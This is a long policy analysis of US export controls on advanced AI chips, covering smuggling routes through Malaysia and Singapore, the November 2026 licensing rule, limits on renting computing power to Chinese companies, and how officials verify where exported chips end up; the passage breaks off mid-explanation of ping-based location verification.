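The 2022 and 2023 controls blocked direct sales to China and required licences for many riskier countries, but not for Malaysia or Singapore. A company in either country could order advanced AI chips about as easily as one in Germany. Both countries also have busy ports and large electronics industries, where a few extra server shipments attract little attention.

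Malaysia's data centre boom made it plausible by 2025 that a little-known Malaysian company would order several thousand AI servers, which would have seemed odd in 2021. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that data centre investment rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021, or 0.4 per cent of all approved investment, to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 43.9 per cent. By November the government had approved 117 projects, of which 55 were operating, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

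Much of the demand came from China. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality, which meant that Chinese customers could potentially use American computing power there. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Renting out chips, unlike smuggling them, was generally lawful until November 2026. But it meant that the chips, the Chinese customers and the brokers who dealt with both were already in the same place.

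### What the trade records show

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap of about $3.2 billion consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips.

The reasoning is that a smuggler on this route has to lie only at the Malaysian end. Chinese law does not forbid reselling these chips, so the importer can declare the servers accurately. In Malaysia, an accurate declaration could draw American attention, and since July 2025 the exporter has also needed a Malaysian permit. The exporter is therefore safer declaring the servers as something else or leaving them off the paperwork.

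There are innocent explanations too. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made, but exports by where the goods were going when they left. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore and China an import from Malaysia. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may never appear in Malaysia's export figures, and customs officers in the two countries may classify the same goods differently, one as parts and the other as a complete server. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't, but this matters much less. Even if freight and insurance added 10 per cent, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would rise only to $0.66 billion.

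Some of the servers may also have contained ordinary processors, or chips that Chinese companies could lawfully buy at the time. The gap therefore justifies an investigation, but it doesn't reliably measure smuggling. Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong would help explain the gap, because unusually large figures would suggest that many of the "missing" exports took an indirect route.

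If the whole $3.2 billion consisted of smuggled AI servers, they would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, at the ratio of price to computing power that Epoch AI used for the Supermicro servers. That would be a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling to the end of 2025. Adding this to the known cases could count some servers twice. The customs figures are useful because they do not come from prosecutors or anonymous brokers.

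### Why Singapore's invoices exceed its deliveries

Many of Nvidia's customers centralise their invoices in Singapore, which is why the company's billings to Singapore were more than nine times its shipments there in fiscal 2025. For example, a multinational's Singapore office may order and pay for servers for sites in Johor (the Malaysian state across the strait), Tokyo and Texas, and the server maker ships them directly to each site.

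The practice still helps smugglers, because a supplier that sees Singapore invoices with foreign delivery addresses every day has little reason to question another one.

The new licence requirement depends on where the chips go, so it does not affect most of this billing. A server that a Singapore office pays for needs a licence if it is sent to Johor, in Malaysia, but if it is sent to Tokyo, its destination does not require one.

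### Malaysia's export permit

In July 2025, after smuggling allegations earlier that year, Malaysia began requiring a permit for American AI chips leaving the country. Teoh reports that importers need no licence and that data centres do not have to tell the government who their end users are.

The permit is hard to enforce because customs has no list of the servers that arrive. If 1,000 servers enter Malaysia and 200 leave under a false description, officials cannot find the discrepancy by comparing arrivals with the data centre's stock. Smugglers also do not apply for permits, so officials learn mostly about the shipments of honest exporters.

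In November 2026, according to Teoh, the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether companies had re-exported any imported chips. The check may partly concern chips that left before the permit requirement began. Even so, 16 months after it began, the ministry could not answer the question from its own records.

On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later the ministry denied that it had cleared the company. By 19 November Malaysia was investigating the company, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Johari said then that Malaysia had not yet received evidence that any data centre tenant had re-exported chips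 illegally, and that officials would need names and shipping manifests before accusing anyone.

That is a reasonable standard for accusing a company. Epoch AI's figures, published two months earlier, could not meet it because a national total does not identify an exporter. But a government that waits for foreign evidence will tend to act after the chips have gone. Malaysia seems to recognise this problem, since it is considering a law that would let officials monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

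### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore has relied on its ordinary criminal law, charging three people with fraud in the $390 million server case. Its courts do not try people for breaking American export rules, but lying to a supplier about who will use its servers can be a crime in Singapore. This approach lets Singapore act without adopting another country's controls, but prosecutors have to show that someone lied, so a buyer whose supplier never asks about the end user may have committed no fraud.

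Singapore also examined Megaspeed and several other companies in 2025, and was still investigating Megaspeed in late November 2026. Teoh reports that on 12 November Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during the 2025 investigation. If so, Washington was partly responsible for the failure. Singapore can question directors and seize company records, but the manufacturers' sales files and much of the intelligence about Chinese buyers are in the United States.

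Indonesia provides a better example of cooperation. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request and found unused server racks with no AI processors in them. The empty racks suggest that the chips were never installed there. Local police could search the building, which an American exporter usually cannot do without the customer's consent.

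### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to export or reexport advanced AI chips to the five countries, or to transfer them within any of them. The same rule restricts data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and tightens the checks on chip designers.

The main exemption from the five-country licence is for American companies. Morrison Foerster explains that it covers sales in which the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the chips) or the end user, or the ultimate parent of either, is headquartered in the United States. Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report the transaction.

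The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. If smuggling through Malaysia becomes difficult, a broker can set up a company in a country where exports need no licence. Without the power to add countries, BIS would have to write another rule to cover that one.

BIS also says it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion". It may respond by restricting imports from such a country, adding licence requirements for chips, or lowering the country's status in the US export control system. It can also put foreign companies and individuals on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions are the most serious of these threats, because they could hurt Malaysian exporters that have no part in the server trade.

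Whether a government "tolerates" evasion is a matter of judgment. Malaysia has an export permit and has promised to act against offenders, but it keeps no record of arriving chips. A US official could cite those facts as evidence of good faith or of neglect.

Five days after the rule took effect, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the blacklist. Malaysia told its data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. According to Tan, its trade ministry also pointed out that PT Megaspeed International, one of the three companies BIS had listed under Malaysia, was not Malaysian. It is an Indonesian subsidiary. The mistake is small, but exporters screen their customers against these entries.

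The rule took effect on the day of publication, without prior public comment. Shipments already on their way have a conditional 30-day allowance. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, writes that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain licences, but the rule gives that period to data centres already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. For example, a Malaysian hospital that had paid for servers still in a Taiwanese warehouse on 19 November does not get the 90 days.

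### Two data centres in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company and an American cloud company each own a new data centre on the same road in Johor. Each company orders 500 servers with eight H100s per server from the same factory in Taiwan, and each plans to serve Malaysian banks and retailers. Each order has 4,000 chips, whose TPP adds up to about 63 million.

| | Malaysian-owned data centre | American-owned data centre |
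|---|---|---|
| Before shipment | The seller applies for a licence and waits | The seller confirms where the parent is headquartered |
| Government's first look at the sale | Before the chips leave | When the seller reports it |
| Site security and customer checks | BIS can make them licence conditions | No licence to attach conditions to |
| Selling the servers to another Malaysian company | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
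| Renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

The wait is the main burden on the Malaysian company. If it has borrowed $100 million for the building at 8 per cent, it pays about $667,000 in interest for each month the building has no servers. It may also lose customers, since they can rent from the American company nearby.

A Japanese or British owner would be in the same position as the Malaysian one. The exemption covers only American companies, so a company from an allied country that needs no licence for chips at home would need one for chips in Johor.

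Both orders face nearly the same risks in transit, because the servers leave the same factory and may go through the same port with the same freight company. After delivery, the American owner is probably safer, especially if it is a big cloud company, but the exemption is not limited to those companies. A smuggler could form a parent company in the United States or place an order in a real American company's name. The seller has to catch that before shipment, and BIS can then use the report to look for anything the seller missed.

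### How governments and companies reacted

Singapore said it did "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that the two ministries responsible said in a joint statement that they were studying the details. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" and would scrutinise data centres more closely, because it did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effects.

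Johari told Malaysian operators to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction". Malaysia still planned to ask Washington how the licences would work and how they would affect data centres that serve third parties.

These responses were much milder than the European Commission's objection to the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. The threatened penalties may be one reason. Another may be that Malaysia has a great deal to lose by offending either the United States or China. The United States was its largest source of approved foreign investment in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore at about RM38 billion each (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

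Lenders had reacted before BIS published anything. Banking executives told Teoh in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. One investment banker said that once the United States starts investigating a company, "no lender will touch you". YTL Power lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in a week. Megaspeed's subsidiary had been a tenant of its data centre business, according to a New York Times report that Tan cites. These losses began with the Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of new controls, so the cost of the rule itself is hard to estimate.

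According to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026), projects that depend on Chinese demand were the most exposed, in an industry that already faced questions about financing and returns. The head of the property consultancy Olive Tree told Mustaffa that capital had "become more selective" but had not fled. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project said that up to half of the future capacity that operators had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

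That last figure probably overstates the effect of the rule. The same person said that operators sign for more electricity than they may need in order to lock in the price, and accept a penalty if they don't use it. Malaysia's 117 projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, nearly 17 times the 1.4 gigawatts that Teoh gives for current capacity. Much of that power might never have been used, whatever the export rules were.

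Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data centre company Digital Realty, was cautious, telling reporters that it was "still an interim rule". Nvidia's own rules already required its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. If half of Malaysia's capacity does serve the Chinese market, operators as a group are at about that limit.

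### Do the five countries fit the evidence?

The case for including Malaysia is strong. It rests on the gap in the trade records and on Kondi's research for C4ADS, which traced shipments through the country to Hong Kong and mainland China. Singapore has the $390 million fraud case and Megaspeed's headquarters. The evidence on Indonesia and Thailand is thinner and mostly concerns Megaspeed's subsidiaries there, though the empty Indonesian racks are hard to dismiss.

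Brazil stands out because it does not feature in the public accounts of the Supermicro, Megaspeed or Singapore cases. The published evidence does not explain why it is grouped with Malaysia. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish, or it may expect smugglers to move to Brazil.

Some omissions are also puzzling. Kondi found India on the same kind of route as Malaysia, and prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants turned to a Japanese company after the server maker put a hold on Megaspeed. CSIS named the UAE as a key place for diversion, yet BIS exempted that country's most important buyers in July. Any list of destinations will miss some dishonest companies while covering many honest ones, but this one also seems to reflect how much Washington values each government.

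The licence would still have been useful in the largest known case. Company-1 allegedly bought about 80,000 chips without the capacity to use them. False records might have deceived a licensing officer as well as Supermicro's compliance team. But the officer would not have worked for the seller, and could have asked the local government whether the data centre existed.

### The burden on BIS

BIS now has to review these sales. In Malaysia alone, 62 approved projects were not yet operating in November. Some belong to American companies and others may not need AI chips, but an operator that expands in stages may need several licences. If only a tenth of the 23,500 megawatts powered AI servers, at the 3.1 kilowatts per chip implied by Humain's Saudi plans, those servers would hold about 758,000 chips. BIS approved roughly that many chips for China in six months, reportedly after its head had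 pressed staff to hurry.

The number of forms may matter less than the time it takes to trace each buyer's owners. BIS had already extended a deadline for chip designers in April, partly because it needed more time to process their applications. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, so it is unclear how much say the licensing staff had over their new workload.

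The applications and reports could fill a gap in Malaysia's controls. BIS will receive records of many chips due to arrive in Johor, and Malaysian customs has the permits for chips that leave. If the two governments shared their records, they could look for chips that had arrived, had no permit to leave and were no longer in the data centre. Singapore's complaint about American help in 2025 suggests that the governments will not share records automatically.

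### The advantage for American cloud companies

The exemption favours American companies. They can fill a Malaysian data centre with chips while local competitors wait for permission, then rent computing power to those competitors' customers. In its headline for Tan's article, The Business Times described the curbs as tilting Malaysia's data centres "towards American giants". Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

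The security argument for this treatment is that American regulators can reach the parent company directly and the large cloud companies have good records of where their servers are. But the location of a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to how well it will protect the chips. The Malaysian company in Johor might have better guards and stricter customer checks than a small American competitor, but these don't count towards the exemption.

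Validated end user status would be a fairer test, because BIS examines the buyer's security and customers regardless of the buyer's nationality. Exporting advanced AI chips to Malaysia now requires a licence, so data centres there fall within the 2024 validated end user programme, if BIS still runs it.

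## Chinese companies using chips abroad: ownership and remote access

A Chinese company can use an AI chip without bringing it into China. Its engineers in Shenzhen can log in to a server in Malaysia and work on it much as they would on one at home. The company can buy the server through a foreign subsidiary or rent one from another owner. Because the chips stay outside China either way, BIS has to regulate who owns the buyer and who uses the computing power.

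| | A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys the chips | A foreign data centre rents them to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Licence needed since | November 2023, according to BIS | 19 November 2026 |
| Quantity covered | Any | More than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s |
| Who applies | The seller | The seller, or the data centre if the use changes later |
| How BIS reviews applications | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
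| Chips already in place | Operators may keep using them for now | The data centre has 90 days to get a licence |

BIS would therefore probably refuse a licence to a Chinese subsidiary that wanted to buy 100 H100s in Singapore, but the same subsidiary could rent 700 from a nearby data centre without a licence for the rental. There is some logic to this, because an owner can move or resell servers, while a data centre operator can cut off a customer's access. For training a model, though, renting chips is nearly equivalent to owning them.

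### The ownership statement of 31 May 2026

BIS said in its 31 May notice that sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever it is located. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed in June that the requirement covers servers and other products containing the chips.

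The notice followed an anonymous paper, "The floodgates have quietly opened", which had begun circulating in Washington that week. Its argument rests on a change made by the AI Diffusion Rule, which moved the ultimate-parent test for the most powerful chips from a section about end users into the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, it arguably suspended the test too. If so, Chinese subsidiaries could buy these chips without a licence in any country outside the roughly 45 under controls since 2023.

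BIS replied that it had stopped enforcing only the new parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the test predated the rule. *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, by Hawkins, reports that a BIS official said the gap had never existed and that any company that shipped without a licence had broken the law. But it also reports that at least some Trump officials believed such sales were legal until the notice came out.

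BIS is probably right about what it intended. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the test for the less powerful 3A090.b chips never changed. If there was a gap, a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence for a weaker chip but not for a Blackwell, which no regulator would choose. But exporters have to go by what BIS publishes, and for a year it published no answer. According to Hawkins, the administration had twice drafted rules that would have settled the question.

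The anonymous paper also claimed, without evidence, that in spring 2026 BIS told a company in writing that it needed no licence for such sales. The BIS official called this false, but said the agency was still checking its records for other written communications. Senator Warren asked for any such advice in a July letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. If BIS did give such advice in writing, it would find it hard to punish the company that relied on it.

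Nvidia says the dispute did not affect its own shipments, because BIS had separately sent it a letter requiring a licence to supply Chinese customers anywhere. The doubt was about the companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers, which supply most buyers. Nvidia said these companies had always acted as though there was no gap in the rules. Companies did apply for licences to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, which is some evidence for this.

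### How many chips the subsidiaries may have bought

One industry source told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported this way. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) cites the same figure from the South China Morning Post, which also relied on one source, possibly the same person. Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had occurred.

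Electricity supply gives a rough check on the estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips. At the 3.1 kilowatts per chip implied by Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia, 200,000 chips would need about 620 megawatts, or 44 per cent of Malaysia's current data centre capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. Industry sources say that about half of this capacity serves the Chinese market, but much of that half must go to ordinary computing and to chips that other companies own. The estimate is therefore plausible only if many of the chips went to other countries or were not yet running.

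BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". Without that permission, an operator who knew that someone had exported its chips illegally could break the law just by using them. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define "bona fide operator", which could cover several of the companies involved in one data centre.

*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, treats this permission as a sign that American companies had sold chips to Chinese firms. The permission is weak evidence of such sales, since BIS might have granted it just to reassure operators who were unsure where their chips came from. FDD also wants BIS to start revoking Chinese firms' access to chips they obtained unlawfully. Revocation would address chips that Chinese firms already have, which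 the May notice does not, but it would hurt companies that had misread a rule on which officials disagreed.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion, a written answer about how it interprets its rules, that the EAR do not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore offer remote access to customers in countries where shipping the chips would have required a licence.

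The reasoning is that export rules govern the movement of items, and a rented chip stays in its rack while the customer sends in data and receives results. Similarly, BIS did not treat it as an export when a foreigner ran software on an American server but could not download it or obtain its code.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2025, and this interpretation came to cover most of them.

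The November 2026 rule leaves the old opinions in place, but Wiley says it "materially narrows" them. BIS controls the supply of chips to data centres that will rent them to Chinese companies, but still does not call the rental itself an export. For chips already abroad, it can use the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in what an item is used for, even if the item is not moved.

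The new control apparently does not cover data centres in the United States, because a server installed there directly has not been exported, whoever rents it. American officials can at least search those data centres and question their operators without another government's help.

### What section 744.24 requires

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers these items needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use the items to give companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country more than a certain amount of computing power.

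The EAR's usual broad definition of knowledge applies, so a server maker would struggle to claim ignorance if its customer already rents most of its chips to Alibaba. If the customer has no tenants yet, the server maker may not know who will use the chips, and the duty passes to the data centre when a Chinese company signs up.

The threshold is 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

That is enough for 94 servers with eight chips each, and less than half of the 1,700 H100s a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary buyer in a middle-group country purchase without a licence. Because the limit is set in TPP, it allows fewer chips as chips become more powerful. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 according to Nvidia's published figures, so the limit is 333 B200s.

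A cluster of this size is too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take about ten and a half years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. They could still train smaller models or run a finished one for many users.

The rule is less clear about whose use counts towards the threshold. In explaining it, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rented 100 H100s at the same site, each would be well below the threshold, but their combined 1,000 chips would exceed it, so a cautious operator would count them together.

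An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between its own buildings if the buildings are "linked data centres". According to Morrison Foerster, these are facilities that operate as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data over a network.

The threshold also applies to changes after the chips are bought. If a data centre bought chips to serve Malaysian banks, lost the banks as customers and rented the same chips to a Chinese company a year later, it would need a licence before going over the threshold. It could presumably also go over the threshold without any new rental, if a Chinese company bought one of its existing customers.

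The EAR's *de minimis* provisions can exempt a product made abroad from US control if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS also bars suppliers from relying on this common exemption when they know the product is destined for a prohibited use. A European company that builds American chips into a much larger machine therefore has to check who will use the machine.

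### The exemption for recommender systems

Companies do not need a licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. For example, a data centre can run a Chinese retailer's product recommendations for customers in Jakarta without seeking permission.

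A recommendation system runs on the same chips as a language model. A data centre that rents 2,000 H100s to ByteDance for TikTok's recommendations would have to rely largely on ByteDance's description of the work, unless it could inspect the programs. Metering measures how hard the chips are working but not what they are calculating. A contract could require the customer to use separate servers for recommendations, which would at least make a false description easier to investigate.

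### One customer at two linked sites

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company has data centres in Johor and Kuala Lumpur, and a games company from Shenzhen rents chips at both to train a language model.

| Site | H100s | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Johor | 500 | 7,915,000 |
| Kuala Lumpur | 400 | 6,332,000 |
| Both | 900 | 14,247,000 |

If the sites operate independently, each is below the threshold and the rental needs no licence. If they are linked, their total is about 19 per cent over the threshold, and the cloud company must get a licence or cut the rental by 142 chips.

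Cloud companies often link their sites, for example to keep a service running when one building loses power. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. This could bring the Malaysian company under the threshold, but the games company would lose some protection against failures.

The games company could also keep its 500 chips in Johor and rent the other 400 from a competitor. Neither supplier would be over the limit, and neither would necessarily know about the other. A customer with ten such suppliers could have 7,500 H100s. If it combined them without losing any speed, it could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over a year. Training a single model across ten unconnected sites would be slower and much more awkward, but the customer could easily use them for ten separate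 experiments. The threshold makes large training runs harder to organise but does not cap a Chinese company's total computing power.

### Finding out who owns a customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. At a minimum, a data centre has to find out where the customer is based and who its ultimate owners are. It also has to ask whether the customer will let others use the computing power, because the export control covers indirect access.

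A provider can afford these checks for a large contract. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each chip, 758 H100s cost about $1.1 million a month, some of which the provider can spend on lawyers and company records. Small customers are more of a problem. Five resellers in Singapore could each rent 200 H100s and pass them all to the same Chinese laboratory, which would then have 1,000 chips, while the provider would see only five modest local businesses.

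The rule treats some customers as Chinese even though they don't appear to be. Volvo Cars has its headquarters in Sweden, but its majority owner is Geely, a Chinese carmaker. So a Swedish data centre would apparently need a licence to supply Volvo with more than 758 H100s, for example to develop driver-assistance software. The provider could easily miss this requirement if it screened customers by address.

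Other companies will look Chinese but pass the test. For example, a Singapore start-up might have two founders from Beijing and a Shanghai fund that owns 15 per cent of its shares. It passes if it really runs its business from Singapore and has no parent company. A provider might still turn the start-up away, because losing one customer would do the provider less harm than losing access to Nvidia's next chip.

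A joint venture's ultimate parent is harder to identify. If a Chinese and a Japanese company each own half, it could be either, both or neither. Baker McKenzie notes that lawyers have asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. BIS did not answer the question in its May notice, and may have added to the confusion by referring once to "ultimate parent companies".

### Existing rentals and the 90-day deadline

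Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a growing cloud company, which needs new chips every year, but it matters much less to an operator that plans to run its present servers until they wear out.

Many operators are likely to need a licence. To keep a million H100-equivalents below the threshold, Chinese customers would have to spread them over at least 1,320 unlinked data centres. Some rentals may qualify for the recommender exemption, but BIS could still receive many applications in a short time. Ninety days may also be too short for BIS to decide a complicated case, even if the operator applies promptly.

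BIS also commented on the legality of rentals before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". The objection matters because operators could rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. If BIS now treats some of their earlier deployments as violations, it will be penalising companies for a service it had said was outside its rules.

The older opinions were about providing computing power, so a company that shipped chips to a Chinese-owned data centre still had to pass the ultimate-parent test. Other controls on military and weapons uses also applied. In May 2025 BIS published a policy statement on how its controls might apply to chips for training AI models, and Baker McKenzie advises data centres to keep consulting it as they take on customers.

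### Objections from cloud companies and host countries

Cloud companies will probably be most concerned about the size of the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, both of which Morrison Foerster identifies as key issues for industry comments. A higher threshold would spare more ordinary commercial work but would also make it easier to assemble a large cluster from several suppliers.

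The rule puts both existing business and new construction at risk in host countries such as Malaysia. Operators can apply for licences, look for other customers or keep each site's Chinese business below 758 H100s, and any of these could leave expensive servers idle for a while.

The rule also intrudes further on other countries' sovereignty than controls on hardware sales do. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor may need US government permission to keep serving a Chinese customer long after it has paid for the chips, even if the contract is legal in both Malaysia and China.

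The Treasury Department and the National Security Council chose terms in the rule that BIS staff will have to interpret. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." An operator with a question about linked sites may therefore wait longer for a reply.

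Companies and governments can send comments until 19 January 2027. BIS could then change the rule or clarify it with published answers, as it did in June for the ownership notice. The deadline for existing providers is 29 days after the comment period ends, so most will have to apply for a licence or start moving customers before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

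## Checking where exported chips are

A licence can require a buyer to keep its chips in a particular data centre, but BIS then has to check that they stay there. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. For now, it mostly relies on in-person checks by officials. Congress is considering a legal duty to track advanced AI chips electronically, and Nvidia has begun to require some customers to use tracking software.

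### How officials check

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal auditor, uses the term "end-use checks" for both pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications. In a pre-licence check, officials establish before the sale that the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, they confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as promised.

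The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how a post-shipment verification works. BIS analysts review shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to identify risky shipments. They notify an export control officer, who visits the buyer. The analysts then rate the result as favourable, unfavourable (signs of misuse or diversion) or unverified. A check is unverified if the officer could not complete it, for example because the buyer refused access or the officer could not find the goods. BIS is supposed to put buyers on a watch list after an unfavourable or unverified result.

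BIS had only 11 officers abroad to make end-use checks in 2025. In fiscal 2024, its officers made more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026). If BIS also had 11 officers abroad that year, each averaged about 127 checks, or roughly one every two working days, and covered five or six countries.

Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives a higher starting figure, reporting that BIS wants to increase its officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. BIS may have added officers since 2025, or the 25 may include posts it had not yet filled. The expansion is part of a $450 million budget request for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million in 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. BIS also wants 290 more enforcement agents.

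More money may not be enough. GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed, even though its funding roughly doubled and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024.

In China and Hong Kong, BIS selected 174 exports for post-shipment verification in fiscal 2024, or about one in 10,000. That ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is, because most of the other exports were presumably ordinary goods that didn't need inspection. BIS's poor follow-through on the checks it selected is more worrying. Of the 642 checks selected from fiscal 2020 to 2024, auditors found 99 still open in the BIS case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of those, and analysts had left the other 76 files open past the deadline, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had not put Chinese parties on its watch list after an unsatisfactory check.

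BIS's managers learned of this backlog from the auditors. The case system cannot flag overdue checks, so supervisors have to open the files one at a time to find them. The 23 missed checks covered goods worth a total of $1.75 million, enough for a handful of AI servers at most, so they are evidence of poor management rather than of a large loss of chips. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

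### Why a visit can miss a diversion

An announced visit gives a dishonest owner time to prepare, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did with their dummy servers. An owner with several sites could also move real servers between them, so an inspector who visited Johor on Monday and Kuala Lumpur on Thursday might count the same machines twice. Surprise visits would make both kinds of deception harder, but American officials have no power to search a foreign building and generally need the owner or the local authorities to let them in.

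Serial-number lists do little to show where chips are. The owner usually compiles the list, and can copy the numbers from the servers, send the servers to China, and keep reporting the same correct numbers every six months. Checking the list against the machines is better, but a number printed on a case identifies only the case, not the processors inside it.

Inspectors would learn more by choosing servers at random and switching them on. Suppose an owner has replaced 10 per cent of its servers with dummies, and an inspector tests 20. The chance of finding at least one dummy is:

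1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88 per cent

If the owner has replaced only 5 per cent, the chance falls to 64 per cent. This is a good result for a day's work, but it requires an inspector with technical training, and the finding applies only to that day.

Because on-site inspections take so much labour, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) suggests saving them for high-risk exports. An auditor could instead direct the owner's staff around the building over a video call, but the owner could stage the scene or use AI to generate false video. The paper also suggests that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work, though no system for accrediting them exists yet.

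American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the authorities put trackers in the packaging of Dell and Supermicro servers, and sometimes inside the servers themselves. A hidden tracker can follow a server through ports and warehouses before anyone switches the server on. But investigators have to choose the shipments in advance, and the method works less well once smugglers know to look for trackers.

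### How ping-based location verification works

Ping-based location verification estimates a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing how quickly the chip answers a message. The server, often called a landmark, must be at a known location. The chip must store a secret key, a long number it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one.

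Suppose the landmark is in Singapore:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number over the internet and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives.
4. The landmark uses the public key to check that this particular chip signed this particular number.
5. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

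The number has to be random so that the owner cannot prepare the signature beforehand and store it on a computer near the landmark.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, around two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to travel both ways, so:

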